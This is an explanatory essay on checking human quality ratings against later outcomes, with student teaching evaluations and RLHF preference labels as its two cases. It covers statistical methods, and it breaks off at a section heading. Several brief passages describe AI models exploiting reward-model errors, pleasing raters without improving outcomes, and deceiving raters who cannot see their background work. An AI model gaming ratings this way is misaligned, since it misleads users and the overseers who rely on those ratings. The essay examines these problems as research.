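# Using downstream outcomes to validate human ratings of quality

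## Ratings, later outcomes and what it means to validate one by the other

Universities ask students to score their teachers, and AI companies pay people to choose the better of two answers from a language model. People usually make both kinds of judgment before anyone knows what the teaching or the answer will lead to. Sometimes the consequences are recorded later by someone other than the raters, for example as a grade in the next course. Researchers can then check whether the work that people rated highly also led to good outcomes. Psychologists call this check validation, and they developed its vocabulary for aptitude and personality tests.

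In the last week of Calculus I, a student might rate the teacher 4 out of 5 for overall quality on a university questionnaire. Months later, the student gets a grade in Calculus II. That grade carries some information about the first teacher. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (2016), a review of research on student ratings, treats later results in courses that rely on calculus as a sign of how well someone taught Calculus I.

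Suppose an AI company pays a person, called a labeller, to compare two replies to a request for help contesting a parking fine. Reply A is warm and confident, while reply B is shorter and drier. The labeller picks A. Later a driver sends the city an appeal based on a reply like A, but the labeller never learns whether the city cancels the fine.

The student's 4 and the labeller's choice are both *ratings*, meaning a person's judgments of quality, given as a score or as a choice between two items. The Calculus II grade and the city's decision are *downstream outcomes*, meaning measurable consequences that occur after the rated work and are recorded independently of the rating. To test the ratings, a researcher picks an outcome as the standard, called the *criterion*. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a rating predicts a later criterion.

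Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described an investigator who gives a test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people and computes a correlation. The study concerns predictive validity if some time passes between test and criterion, and concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. A final exam in the same week as the questionnaire therefore tests concurrent validity, while a later grade in Calculus II tests predictive validity, even though both measure learning.

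Strong students will do well in Calculus II after almost any Calculus I teacher, so researchers estimate each teacher's *value-added*, which is how much the teacher changes students' results relative to what those students would have achieved anyway. They then compare each section's average rating with its teacher's value-added.

### How universities use student ratings

A *student evaluation of teaching* is a questionnaire on which students rate a course and its teacher, usually before they know their final grade. Colleges use the results in decisions about hiring, firing, reappointment, promotion, tenure and merit pay, according to *Student evaluations of teaching* (2017), a study of ratings in quantitative courses.

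J. Elizabeth Miller and Peter Seldin surveyed the deans of US liberal arts colleges about how they judged teaching and reported the results in an article for the American Association of University Professors. In 2010, 94.2 percent of the colleges always used systematic student ratings, up from 88.1 percent in 2000. Only 7.2 percent always used long-term follow-up of students, and 2.2 percent always used students' exam performance.

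Those figures are old and cover one type of college, but a small recent sample shows a similar pattern. *Current Sources of Evidence* (2025), a snapshot of about a dozen US institutions by SERC, an education centre at Carleton College, found end-of-semester surveys at all of them and outcome data at very few. Ten of the twelve gave staff no guidance on interpreting the survey results, and all twelve were unhappy with their current questions. So colleges mostly act on ratings without comparing them with outcomes, although their registrars hold the later grades.

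Since June 2025, section 3345.452 of the Ohio Revised Code has required student evaluations to make up at least 25 percent of the teaching part of a professor's annual evaluation at a state institution. Signal Akron, a local news outlet, reported that under the same legislation a tenured professor who "does not meet performance expectations" in one category two years running faces a further review. Auburn University, by contrast, bars questions about an instructor's overall effectiveness from annual reviews and from decisions on employment, promotion and tenure, because it considers the reliability and validity of such questions poor.

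### How AI developers use preference labels

AI developers use ratings more mechanically, to train their systems. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a system to produce outputs that score well with raters, or with a model that predicts what raters will prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early and influential version, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

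The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers that GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers that the model gave to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair gives a *preference label*, a record of which of two AI outputs a rater preferred. The team then used these labels to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It was trained to give higher numbers to the answers raters preferred.

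In the last stage, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training procedure shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, to limit how far it could exploit errors in the reward model. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, so the reward model had no way to learn anything the contractors had overlooked.

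RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reward correctness directly. Preference labels are used mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule. Some labels now come from AI systems instead of people.

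The link between labels and scores is usually a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

where exp(a) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. For each label, the training procedure takes the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice and computes its negative logarithm. It then adjusts the model to make the average of these penalties as small as possible.

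Suppose that 100 labellers compare the two replies about the parking fine and 80 of them choose A. Equal scores would give an average penalty of 0.69. The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when a − b equals the logarithm of 80/20, which is about 1.39. The formula then returns 1 / (1 + exp(−1.39)), or 0.80, which matches the labellers. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the data perfectly, and so do 6.39 and 5, because only the difference enters the formula. (Real datasets seldom have 100 votes on one pair. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by a single contractor and relied on the model to generalise across prompts.)

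Suppose the confident letter in reply A cites a rule that does not apply, and appeals based on that letter fail more often than appeals based on reply B. The fitted difference is still 1.39 in favour of A, because the calculation does not include whether appeals succeed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise interprets the score as representing whatever aspects of the response the rater is using. It therefore recommends judging a reward model by its downstream behaviour as well as by how well it predicts held-out labels.

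A preference label also doesn't show how good either answer is, because it only ranks the two against each other. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of those offered, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

### Agreement, measurement and prediction

Discussions of ratings often conflate three questions: whether raters agree with each other, whether their ratings measure the quality they were asked to judge, and whether those ratings predict the later outcomes that matter. A yes to one can leave the others unanswered.

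Agreement between raters is the easiest to check because it requires only a second rater. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, collected four judgments on each of 1,752 items and reported 67 percent agreement between each rater and the rest. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so these raters shared much of their judgment but still often disagreed.

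A related test is whether a reward model can predict the preferences of labellers whose ratings were not in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent for the held-out labellers, against 72.4 percent for those in the training groups. The small drop is good evidence that the model had not simply learned the quirks of a few contractors. But the test still measures agreement, because a prediction counts as correct when it matches a labeller's preference. Every labeller could like a confident appeal letter, and the appeal could still fail.

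*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared the researchers' own choices with those of paid labellers. The two groups agreed 38 percent of the time on a sentiment task and 46 percent on summaries, where guessing would have given 25 percent. The paper warns that when the same pool of labellers both trains and tests a model, a good result shows that the model has learned to match those people, but not that their evaluations "capture what we really care about".

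Ratings can also fail as measurements, even when they are consistent. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that preference labels may not record genuine preferences, uses the word "helpful" as an example. One rater takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may give the same verdict on the same answer every time, and so pass a check for consistency, even though the three are rating different things. Inconsistent raters also affect the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent ones, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that developers should ask whether responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. That order seems right, but a genuine and well-understood preference can still be a poor forecast of later outcomes.

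Section 3345.451 of the Ohio Revised Code requires state institutions to ask students, in a questionnaire, whether a teacher keeps the classroom "free of political, racial, gender, and religious bias". Students may answer accurately, and their answers may belong in a professor's evaluation, even if they don't predict how the class will do in Calculus II.

A score can also be useful solely because it predicts an outcome. Cronbach and Meehl noted that an employer may care a great deal about a block test that predicts job performance, even though the employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. By that standard, a student rating would be useful to a promotion committee if it predicted later learning, even if students were responding to something else, such as how organised the teacher seemed.

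Whether ratings count as valid depends on the outcome used to check them. At the US Air Force Academy, Calculus I teachers with higher ratings added more to students' results in their own course but less to results in the follow-on courses that require it and build on it. Someone who checked the ratings only against the first exam would have called them valid. The later outcome is not automatically the better standard, however. Grades in Calculus II leave out much that people value in a teacher, such as getting students interested in the subject, and a city may cancel a parking fine for reasons unrelated to the letter contesting it.

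Cronbach and Meehl noted that early intelligence tests won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Human ratings were then the criterion for validating the test. By the 1950s, psychologists trusted the test more than the ratings. If a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, they looked for what had distorted the teachers' view. Later evidence can thus overturn the choice of criterion. When no available criterion is fully adequate, the investigator has to draw on several kinds of evidence about what the ratings measure, a broader task that Cronbach and Meehl called construct validation.

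### Where the two cases differ

By the last week of term, students rating a course have attended the lectures, done the homework and found out where they got stuck. They will also be the ones taking Calculus II, so their forecast is about their own education, though it may be wrong.

Paid labellers usually rate on someone else's behalf. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and acknowledged that this inference could be wrong. The labellers followed written instructions and could not see how an answer would be used. At one stage the team asked them to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The team replaced it with narrower questions that labellers could answer from the text alone, such as whether an output contained violent content.

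A labeller can therefore misjudge what the user wanted as well as what would work. Either mistake can create a gap between labels and outcomes, but the first doesn't arise with student ratings. Lambert says it is an open question whether the preferences professionals express at work carry over to the people who use the product, and whether labellers follow their instructions or their own values.

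Some AI ratings come from users. Chat products let people give a reply a thumbs-up or choose between two versions, and these users know their own purpose, much as students do. But they often rate the reply as soon as they have read it. The driver with the parking fine, for example, might rate the letter before posting it.

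## How to measure whether ratings predict outcomes

University teaching is a convenient example of how to test ratings against outcomes, because registrars keep records for years. A researcher chooses an outcome, links it to the ratings, adjusts for differences between the students who chose each teacher, estimates how the ratings relate to the outcome, and states how uncertain the estimate is. A mistake at any step can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the ratings are useful. Warnick, Light and Yim (2025), in *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education*, took most of these steps for 33 public universities in Texas.

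### Choosing the criterion and linking the records

Warnick and colleagues used two outcomes: a student's grade average in the following semester, and their earnings six years after entering college. Grades are available quickly and matter to students, because they affect graduation and entry to graduate school. But the university assigns them itself, and grading habits vary by subject, teacher and year. Earnings come from the labour market and are comparable across subjects, but researchers must wait years for them.

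The outcome itself may be a poor standard. If a teacher's students go on to choose leniently graded courses, their averages rise although they have learned nothing extra. A teacher who talks students out of social work and into finance may raise their earnings without teaching them any more than a colleague would. The problem is more awkward in research on hiring. Most employment studies measure job performance by supervisors' ratings (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006, *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*), so they check one judgment against another.

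Any single outcome can mislead, as grades do when teachers mark leniently, but I don't think this is a reason to give up on outcomes. A common exam, marked by people who did not teach the class, removes most of the leniency problem. Using two criteria with different faults also helps, because a lenient grader can inflate a student's transcript more easily than their salary. The choice of criterion can change the conclusion. At Texas Tech, student evaluations had a mild positive correlation with teachers' effects on later grades and none with their effects on earnings. Researchers should therefore name the criterion before they see the results, since someone who tries ten outcomes will probably find one that supports their hypothesis.

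Some information is lost when ratings are linked to outcomes. The Texas data join transcripts to the state's unemployment insurance system, which has no earnings for people who are self-employed or have left Texas. Warnick and colleagues could observe earnings for 85 percent of students. They matched Texas Tech's evaluations to teachers through course identifiers, which link a score to a class but not to the student who gave it. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared ratings of school lessons with pupils' learning and had a similar mismatch, because the ratings described single lessons while the learning measure covered a teacher's whole year. Most preference labels have no identifier that links them to an outcome record. For example, a labeller's choice between two letters appealing a parking fine can't be linked to the city's file on the fine.

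### Removing self-selection

College students largely choose their own teachers. If ambitious students seek out highly rated ones, their later grades will be good no matter who taught them, and the ratings will seem to predict learning. This is called confounding, where a third factor, here ambition, affects both which teacher a student gets and the student's later grades.

Warnick and colleagues give the example of organic chemistry, which some students take to get into medical school and others to become chemists. The premedical students have a reason to look for the teacher who gives high grades, while the future chemists have a reason to look for the one who teaches the most chemistry. Comparing the lifetime earnings of the two teachers' former students would therefore partly compare doctors with chemists.

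Random assignment removes the problem because students' ambition and career plans no longer affect which teacher they get. With enough students, each teacher gets about the same mix, and any remaining difference in results comes from the teaching or from chance, which the standard error measures. Purdue University came close to this in 2018, when it began assigning courses from students' ranked preferences and breaking ties at random. Students with nearly identical rankings had nearly identical chances of getting each teacher, so Warnick and colleagues compared those students with each other.

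Where there is no lottery, researchers have to adjust for the differences they can see. The usual value-added model splits each student's result into parts:

result = background + classmates + course + term + teacher + remainder

The researcher estimates the first four parts from the data and subtracts them. The average remainder across all of a teacher's students is a first estimate of that teacher's value-added.

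That average is unreliable for a teacher with few students, since a handful of lucky exam days can move it. Researchers therefore pull each estimate towards the overall mean, which is called shrinkage. In the simplest case they multiply the average by

V / (V + E/n)

where V is the variance of true value-added across teachers, E is the variance of the remainder across students, and n is the number of students. Warnick and colleagues put the standard deviation between teachers at 0.13 grade points. Suppose the standard deviation of the remainder is 0.65. The multiplier is then n / (n + 25). If a teacher's students beat expectations by 0.20 grade points, the shrunken estimate is 0.10 with 25 students and 0.16 with 100. (Shrunken estimates are best for predicting how a teacher's next students will do. When value-added is the outcome in a regression, Warnick and colleagues use the plain averages,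 because random noise in an outcome does not bias the slope.)

A forecast test shows whether adjusting for differences between students removed the bias from value-added estimates. Warnick and colleagues estimated instructors' value-added at Purdue from the years before a new policy made the assignment of students to instructors partly random, then checked whether the estimates predicted student results under that policy. Unbiased estimates would give a coefficient of 1. Adjusting for earlier grades, entrance scores and background, which is usually enough in schools, gave 0.33, so only a third of any predicted advantage appeared.

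Their own method also groups students by the courses they took earlier, on the theory that those courses reflect a student's plans. This raised the coefficients at Purdue to between 0.70 and 0.90, and the method's rankings of teachers correlated at 0.83 with those from the lottery. In Texas, where there was no lottery, they used unexpected changes in who taught what, and three-quarters of the coefficients fell between 0.75 and 1.25. Grouping students by transcript can apparently remove most of the bias that a lottery would, though a coefficient of 0.70 still leaves a fair amount.

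### Estimating the relation

With a rating and a value-added estimate for each teacher, the usual summary is a correlation. Spearman (1910) complained that such a figure has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently someone happened to measure the two things. Random error in either one pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome)

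Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. Suppose the true correlation between the ratings and the outcome is 0.5, the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, and the outcome, a value-added estimate, has a reliability of 0.4. The study will then show a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.28.

Dividing 0.28 by 0.57 recovers the 0.5, but this correction does not change the quality of the measures or their predictive power, a warning Schumacker repeats in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*. A promotion committee has to work with the noisy ratings it has, so for practical purposes Hunter and colleagues correct only for error in the outcome, which here gives 0.45. The correction also applies only to random error. If students consistently give higher scores to good-looking teachers, the ratings will be reliable and the formula will not remove the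 bias.

A second effect appears when the study covers only part of the range of ratings. A college that dismisses its lowest-rated teachers has later results only for the rest, whose ratings are closer together. Let u be the standard deviation of ratings in the group studied, divided by the standard deviation in the full group. Hunter and colleagues give the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × u / √(1 + (u² − 1) × true correlation²)

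If only half the original spread remains, u is 0.5. With a true correlation of 0.5, the number under the root is 1 − 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.8125, and the observed correlation is about 0.28. So a reported correlation of 0.28 could result from noisy measures or a narrow sample, or the true correlation could be about 0.28.

*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics text, shows the effect in real data on 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two US college admission tests. The scores correlate at 0.66 overall but at 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, where u is 0.51. Applying the formula in reverse to the narrower group's correlation gives 0.68, close to the full-sample figure.

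The correction worked there because the cut depended on the SAT score alone. Gross and Fleischman explain in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* that the correction requires that kind of selection, plus a straight-line relation with even scatter around it. Colleges that dismiss teachers look at research and colleagues' opinions as well as ratings, so the restriction is indirect.

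Specialists disagree about how to correct for range restriction. Hunter and colleagues argued that reviewers had used the wrong formula for indirect restriction and had underestimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25 percent. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that reviewers had systematically overcorrected, and that hiring methods have considerably lower predictive validity than people had thought. Because of this dispute, a study should report the uncorrected correlation alongside the corrected one.

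Corrections also increase uncertainty. A correlation of 0.28 across 50 teachers has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.00 to 0.52. Dividing by 0.57 to correct for attenuation widens this to between 0.00 and 0.92, even before allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities. The interval would be about as wide even if those 50 teachers taught 5,000 students, because the comparison is between teachers. *Direct Selection* recommends bootstrapping when the raw data are available, which means drawing many new samples from the data and repeating the whole calculation on each. In a study of teachers, each draw should select a teacher together with all of that teacher's students.

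Hardy and Kim use Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret when scales differ. For every pair of lessons, they check whether pupils learned more in the lesson with the higher rating. Tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so without ties a tau of 0.2 means that 60 percent agree. They also compare the result with simple alternatives, such as the teacher's years of experience or earlier value-added. This seems sensible, because outcomes in education are so noisy that even a good predictor will have a small correlation with them.

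### Outcomes missing for whatever the rating rejected

The range-restriction formula corrects for missing cases by assuming they follow the same line as the observed ones. This assumption is hard to defend when the people who rejected those cases knew something the records leave out. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues addressed it in a 2018 study of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. The judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom, so detained defendants could be riskier than released ones with the same file.

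Both teams used differences between judges. When courts assign cases more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, so researchers can observe those people's outcomes. If every judge would detain someone, that person's outcome stays unknown.

Preference labels have the same gap. If the driver posts letter A, nobody learns how the city would have answered letter B. A developer could fill the gap by delivering a random share of the answers that raters rejected, but this is hard to justify when the rejected answer might hurt someone. (Raters who see outcomes only for what they approved can also draw the wrong lessons from them.)

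Technology companies have a similar problem in their own experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Companies tend to stop a trial early when a change looks clearly bad, so most of their long-run evidence is about changes that looked good at first. Anyone who uses that evidence to judge a short-term measure has to assume that the measure predicts long-run results equally well for bad changes.

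### Combining many ratings with few outcomes

Because ratings are inexpensive to collect and outcomes take a long time to observe, statisticians have developed ways to combine many ratings with a few outcomes. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) present one such method, called the surrogate index, for experiments whose real outcome is years away. It requires two datasets. The experiment records who received a treatment and some short-term measures, called surrogates. An older dataset has the same surrogates and the long-term outcome. The researcher uses the older data to learn how the surrogates predict the outcome, then applies that prediction to the people in the experiment.

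Suppose a training program raises teachers' ratings by 0.3 points and their students' exam scores by 2 points. In older data, each extra rating point is associated with 0.05 more grade points in the follow-on course, and each extra exam point with 0.04 more grade points. The program's estimated effect on follow-on grades is 0.3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.04, or 0.095 grade points.

The estimate is right only under three assumptions. The first is that assignment to the training was random, or as good as random after adjusting for recorded background. The second, called surrogacy, is that once the surrogates and background are known, knowing who received the training doesn't help predict the outcome. This fails if the training also affects the outcome by building students' confidence in ways that neither ratings nor exams pick up. It can also fail if an unmeasured factor affects both the surrogates and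 the outcome. The third, called comparability, is that the surrogates predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues illustrate this risk with advertising. Clicks predict purchases when adverts are informative, but clickbait brings clicks without purchases. Similarly, teaching to the test raises exam scores without a matching gain in learning, and training an AI system to please raters may raise ratings without improving outcomes. Using several surrogates reduces the risk, because a treatment is less likely to distort all of them.

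The two datasets alone cannot show whether the assumptions hold, so Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. The programme had raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over that time. The team hid the long-term results and predicted them from early ones, using data from three other Californian sites. They estimated an effect of 6.1 points from six quarters of early data, but only 1.1 from a single quarter. Assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last gave an overestimate of 11.7 points, because the effect faded.

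Other checks of surrogate indices, which predict long-term outcomes from short-term measures, gave more mixed results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with actual revenue over 18 months and could not distinguish the two estimates after the first month. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) used nine long-run randomised trials in development economics and found that surrogate estimates tended to be too low, though more precise. Hidden confounding can instead make estimates too high, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). For example, people with a lot of free time may use a service heavily now and also stay with it longer, which makes early use look more important than it is. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends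 the method to cases with hidden confounding.

The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' report were not very worried about using short-term measures. They thought it rare for an effect to change sign over time, and cited 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95 percent of the time. But matching decisions don't show that a short-term measure gets the size of the effect right. The naive Riverside estimate also had the right sign, but it was nearly twice the true effect.

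The exceptions they listed include changes to content quality, which people often ask raters to judge. When Facebook stopped using several quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts also warned that standard confidence intervals for a surrogate index can be too narrow because they don't account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong. They think validating an index requires at least some long experiments.

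*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applied the idea to AI systems that score other systems' answers. The study used a small set of trusted labels to learn how to predict such labels from the scores, then checked the predictions against a further sample of trusted labels for each new system. On 4,961 prompts, the predictions held for ordinary variants but failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose true average was 0.31 below the prediction. Confidence intervals based on the raw scores missed the true value in all 50 runs. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, however, so the study supports the audit procedure but does not show whether the scores predict outcomes for users.

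*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the researcher has predictions for all the cases of interest and real outcomes for a small random sample of them. The estimate of the average outcome is the average prediction across all cases minus the average prediction error in the sample.

Suppose a city receives 10,000 appeal letters, and a model uses labellers' ratings to predict each letter's chance of success. The predictions average 70 percent. For 200 letters picked at random, a researcher looks up the city's decisions and finds that 60 percent succeeded, where the model had predicted 72 percent. The model was 12 points too optimistic, so the estimate for all the letters is 58 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is

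1.96 × √(variance of prediction errors / 200 + variance of predictions / 10,000)

The 200 decisions alone would give a margin of 6.8 points. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.28 and correlate with the decisions at 0.72, the combined margin is 4.8 points. If the correlation is only 0.2, the combined margin is 7.1 points, and the researcher would do better to ignore the predictions.

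*PPI++* (2023) deals with that risk by weighting the predictions by how good they are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased. But the researcher has to estimate the best weight, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that this reduces the method's benefit. As a rule of thumb, one version of the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and real outcomes exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of real outcomes. That is about 0.35 with 20 outcomes and 0.10 with 200.

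The original method also requires a prediction model built from separate data. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, remove that requirement by training the model on the small sample and correcting for the model's errors. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how many real outcomes a planned study needs. According to the paper, researchers who treat predictions as real outcomes will choose samples that are too small.

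Prediction-powered inference avoids the surrogacy assumption because it measures the errors directly. But it needs outcomes from the same population, and in its basic form the cases with outcomes must resemble the rest. Selective labels violate that condition. For example, if the 200 decisions covered only letters that labellers liked, the correction could be wrong for all the other letters.

The method also depends on having a good criterion. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied an extension of the method to 39,716 comparisons between chatbots, where labels from GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices 68 percent of the time. Because the criterion was itself a human preference, the result concerns agreement rather than later outcomes.

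### What a mismatch can mean

If ratings and outcomes still disagree after all this, the raters may have done their job well. The disagreement has at least five possible explanations, and several can be true at once.

- The raters tried to judge what the criterion measures and got it wrong. More time or better information should then bring their ratings closer to the outcome.
- They were rating something else. Students may have scored how interesting Calculus I was, in which case their ratings might predict who takes more mathematics, even if they fail to predict grades.
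- The criterion is bad. A common exam might then agree with the ratings where course grades did not.
- The measures are noisy. Averaging each teacher's ratings and results over more classes should then raise the correlation.
- Confounding has hidden or reversed the relation. Weak students might seek out the teachers with the best ratings, for example, and drag down those teachers' results. Random assignment would then change the answer.

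## Why raters often never see the outcome

When ratings fail to predict an outcome, a likely reason is that the raters didn't know what would happen. Most never find out afterwards, so they can't learn from their mistakes. Six conditions prevent raters from learning outcomes, and a paid labeller comparing two appeal letters can face all six at once.

### How outcomes stay out of sight

Raters usually submit their ratings before the outcome is known. When students get their Calculus II grades, nobody asks them to reconsider the 4 they gave their Calculus I teacher. A labeller picks an appeal letter in minutes, but the city may take weeks to decide the appeal.

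Sometimes the outcome affects someone other than the rater. Nursing students might give top marks to a pharmacology teacher who skips dosage calculations, and their future patients would bear the risk. A programmer may like code written by an AI model because it runs, while customers encounter its bugs.

Many raters also stand in for the real user. A school principal who observes a lesson judges it on behalf of the pupils, but already knows the material they are hearing for the first time. Labellers stand in for the person who wrote the prompt but never meet them, so they don't hear even the casual complaints that a friend who had helped with a letter would hear.

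Raters also face the selective labels problem, because nobody tries the rejected alternative. A student who took Calculus I with one teacher can't find out what grade they would have got after a term with another, just as the driver who sends letter A can't find out how letter B would have done.

Part of the work may be hidden from raters. Students see the lectures, but most don't know the syllabus of the follow-on course, so they may not notice that the teacher left out a chapter that course relies on. AI assistants increasingly do work in the background, such as reading websites or running commands. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the online content behind it.

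Finally, some effects show only in averages over many cases. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.13 grade points between teachers and 0.65 among similar students, a student whose teacher is one standard deviation above average will earn higher grades than a similar student of an average teacher only about 56 percent of the time. Likewise, if letters like A win 65 percent of appeals and letters like B win 60 percent, a researcher needs about 1,500 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A labeller who followed up ten letters would learn almost nothing about which kind wins more often.

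### What people learn from partial feedback

Psychologists have long asked why people stay confident in judgments that have little or no validity. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, restated their 1978 answer that people who act on their own judgments usually see results only for the options they approved. An employer sees how its recruits perform, but not how rejected applicants would have performed.

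Suppose 80 of 100 job applicants would succeed if hired without a selection test. That share, 80 percent, is the base rate. The share of applicants hired is the selection ratio. Schmidt (1979) argued that a test's practical value depends on such features of the situation as well as on its correlation with performance.

The employer hires 50 of the applicants at random. On average, 40 of the 50 will succeed, and the employer may conclude from this 80 percent success rate that it is good at choosing people. Another 40 of the rejected applicants would also have succeeded, but the employer never finds that out. Even if it had hired all 20 of the applicants who would fail, 30 of its 50 recruits would have succeeded.

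Real skill would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the employer's ratings correlated with performance at 0.3, and both followed a bell curve, about 43 of the 50 recruits would succeed. An employer choosing recruits at random would do at least that well about one time in ten.

The way people are treated after selection can make the selector look even more skilled. If the employer hires at random but gives every recruit a mentor, and mentoring prevents half of the expected failures, 45 out of 50 recruits succeed, which is more than the skilled employer achieved without mentoring.

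Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who gives better service to the customers he expects to tip well. If good service brings larger tips, his predictions will come true even if he can't judge customers at all. He could test himself by giving poor service to some promising customers and good service to some unpromising ones, but if his judgment is good, the test will cost him money. Similarly, if an AI company sends out only the answers its labellers approved and finds that 80 percent of users are satisfied, it has learned little about how well its labellers judge answers, because it doesn't know how users would have liked the rest.

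Hogarth later called situations like these *wicked* learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the right judgments. His standard example of a wicked environment involves a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was known for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted the disease, and the patients later fell ill because he was spreading it with his hands.

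Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the distinction more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases they later have to judge. The two sets match in a kind environment, except for random error, but differ systematically in a wicked one, for example because failures are missing from the first set or the mix of cases has changed. Labellers who learned to rate answers from weaker models might have found that fluent writing was a sign of a careful answer. If newer models write fluently even when they are wrong, that lesson will mislead the labellers, and more practice on the old answers won't correct it.

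According to Hogarth and colleagues, a kind environment is necessary for accurate intuition but doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. With enough noise, people may predict less accurately in a kind environment than in some wicked ones. A student who got every later grade promptly and accurately would still struggle to work out how much each earlier teacher had contributed to them.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar position in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, although Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. They agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn those cues. The expert's confidence is a poor indicator of whether either condition is met.

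Appeals against parking fines probably pass the test of regularity, since a letter that cites the right rule should do better than one that doesn't. Labellers fail the test of opportunity because they never learn the results. Students do get results, but a degree contains few pairs of linked courses, and each pair gives a student only one grade. Kahneman and Klein also note that professionals can be expert in one part of their job and unskilled in another. An experienced labeller may be very good at spotting a broken instruction, which can be checked in the text, but no better than a beginner at predicting what a city will decide.

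Regular feedback seems to keep people's confidence in line with their accuracy. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, reports some evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters, who all regularly learn how their judgments turned out, show little or no overconfidence.

Without feedback, raters may rely on how confident an answer sounds. In one experiment reported by Sah (2013), people gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident but inaccurate. In another, where feedback on accuracy was missing or costly, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The experiments tested advice, not AI training, but a labeller reading a warm and confident appeal letter is in much the same position as the people who had no feedback.

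Raters who can't see the outcome may still know something relevant. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person chooses between two AI systems, one with the information needed to answer a question and one that can only produce something plausible. She can't tell which is which but has some imperfect knowledge of the answer. If both answers fit what she knows, she favours the more extreme one, because it is less likely to be an attempt to please her. Comparisons can therefore reward informed answers even when nobody checks the result, although real labellers may not reason this carefully.

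### Training on what the rater believes happened

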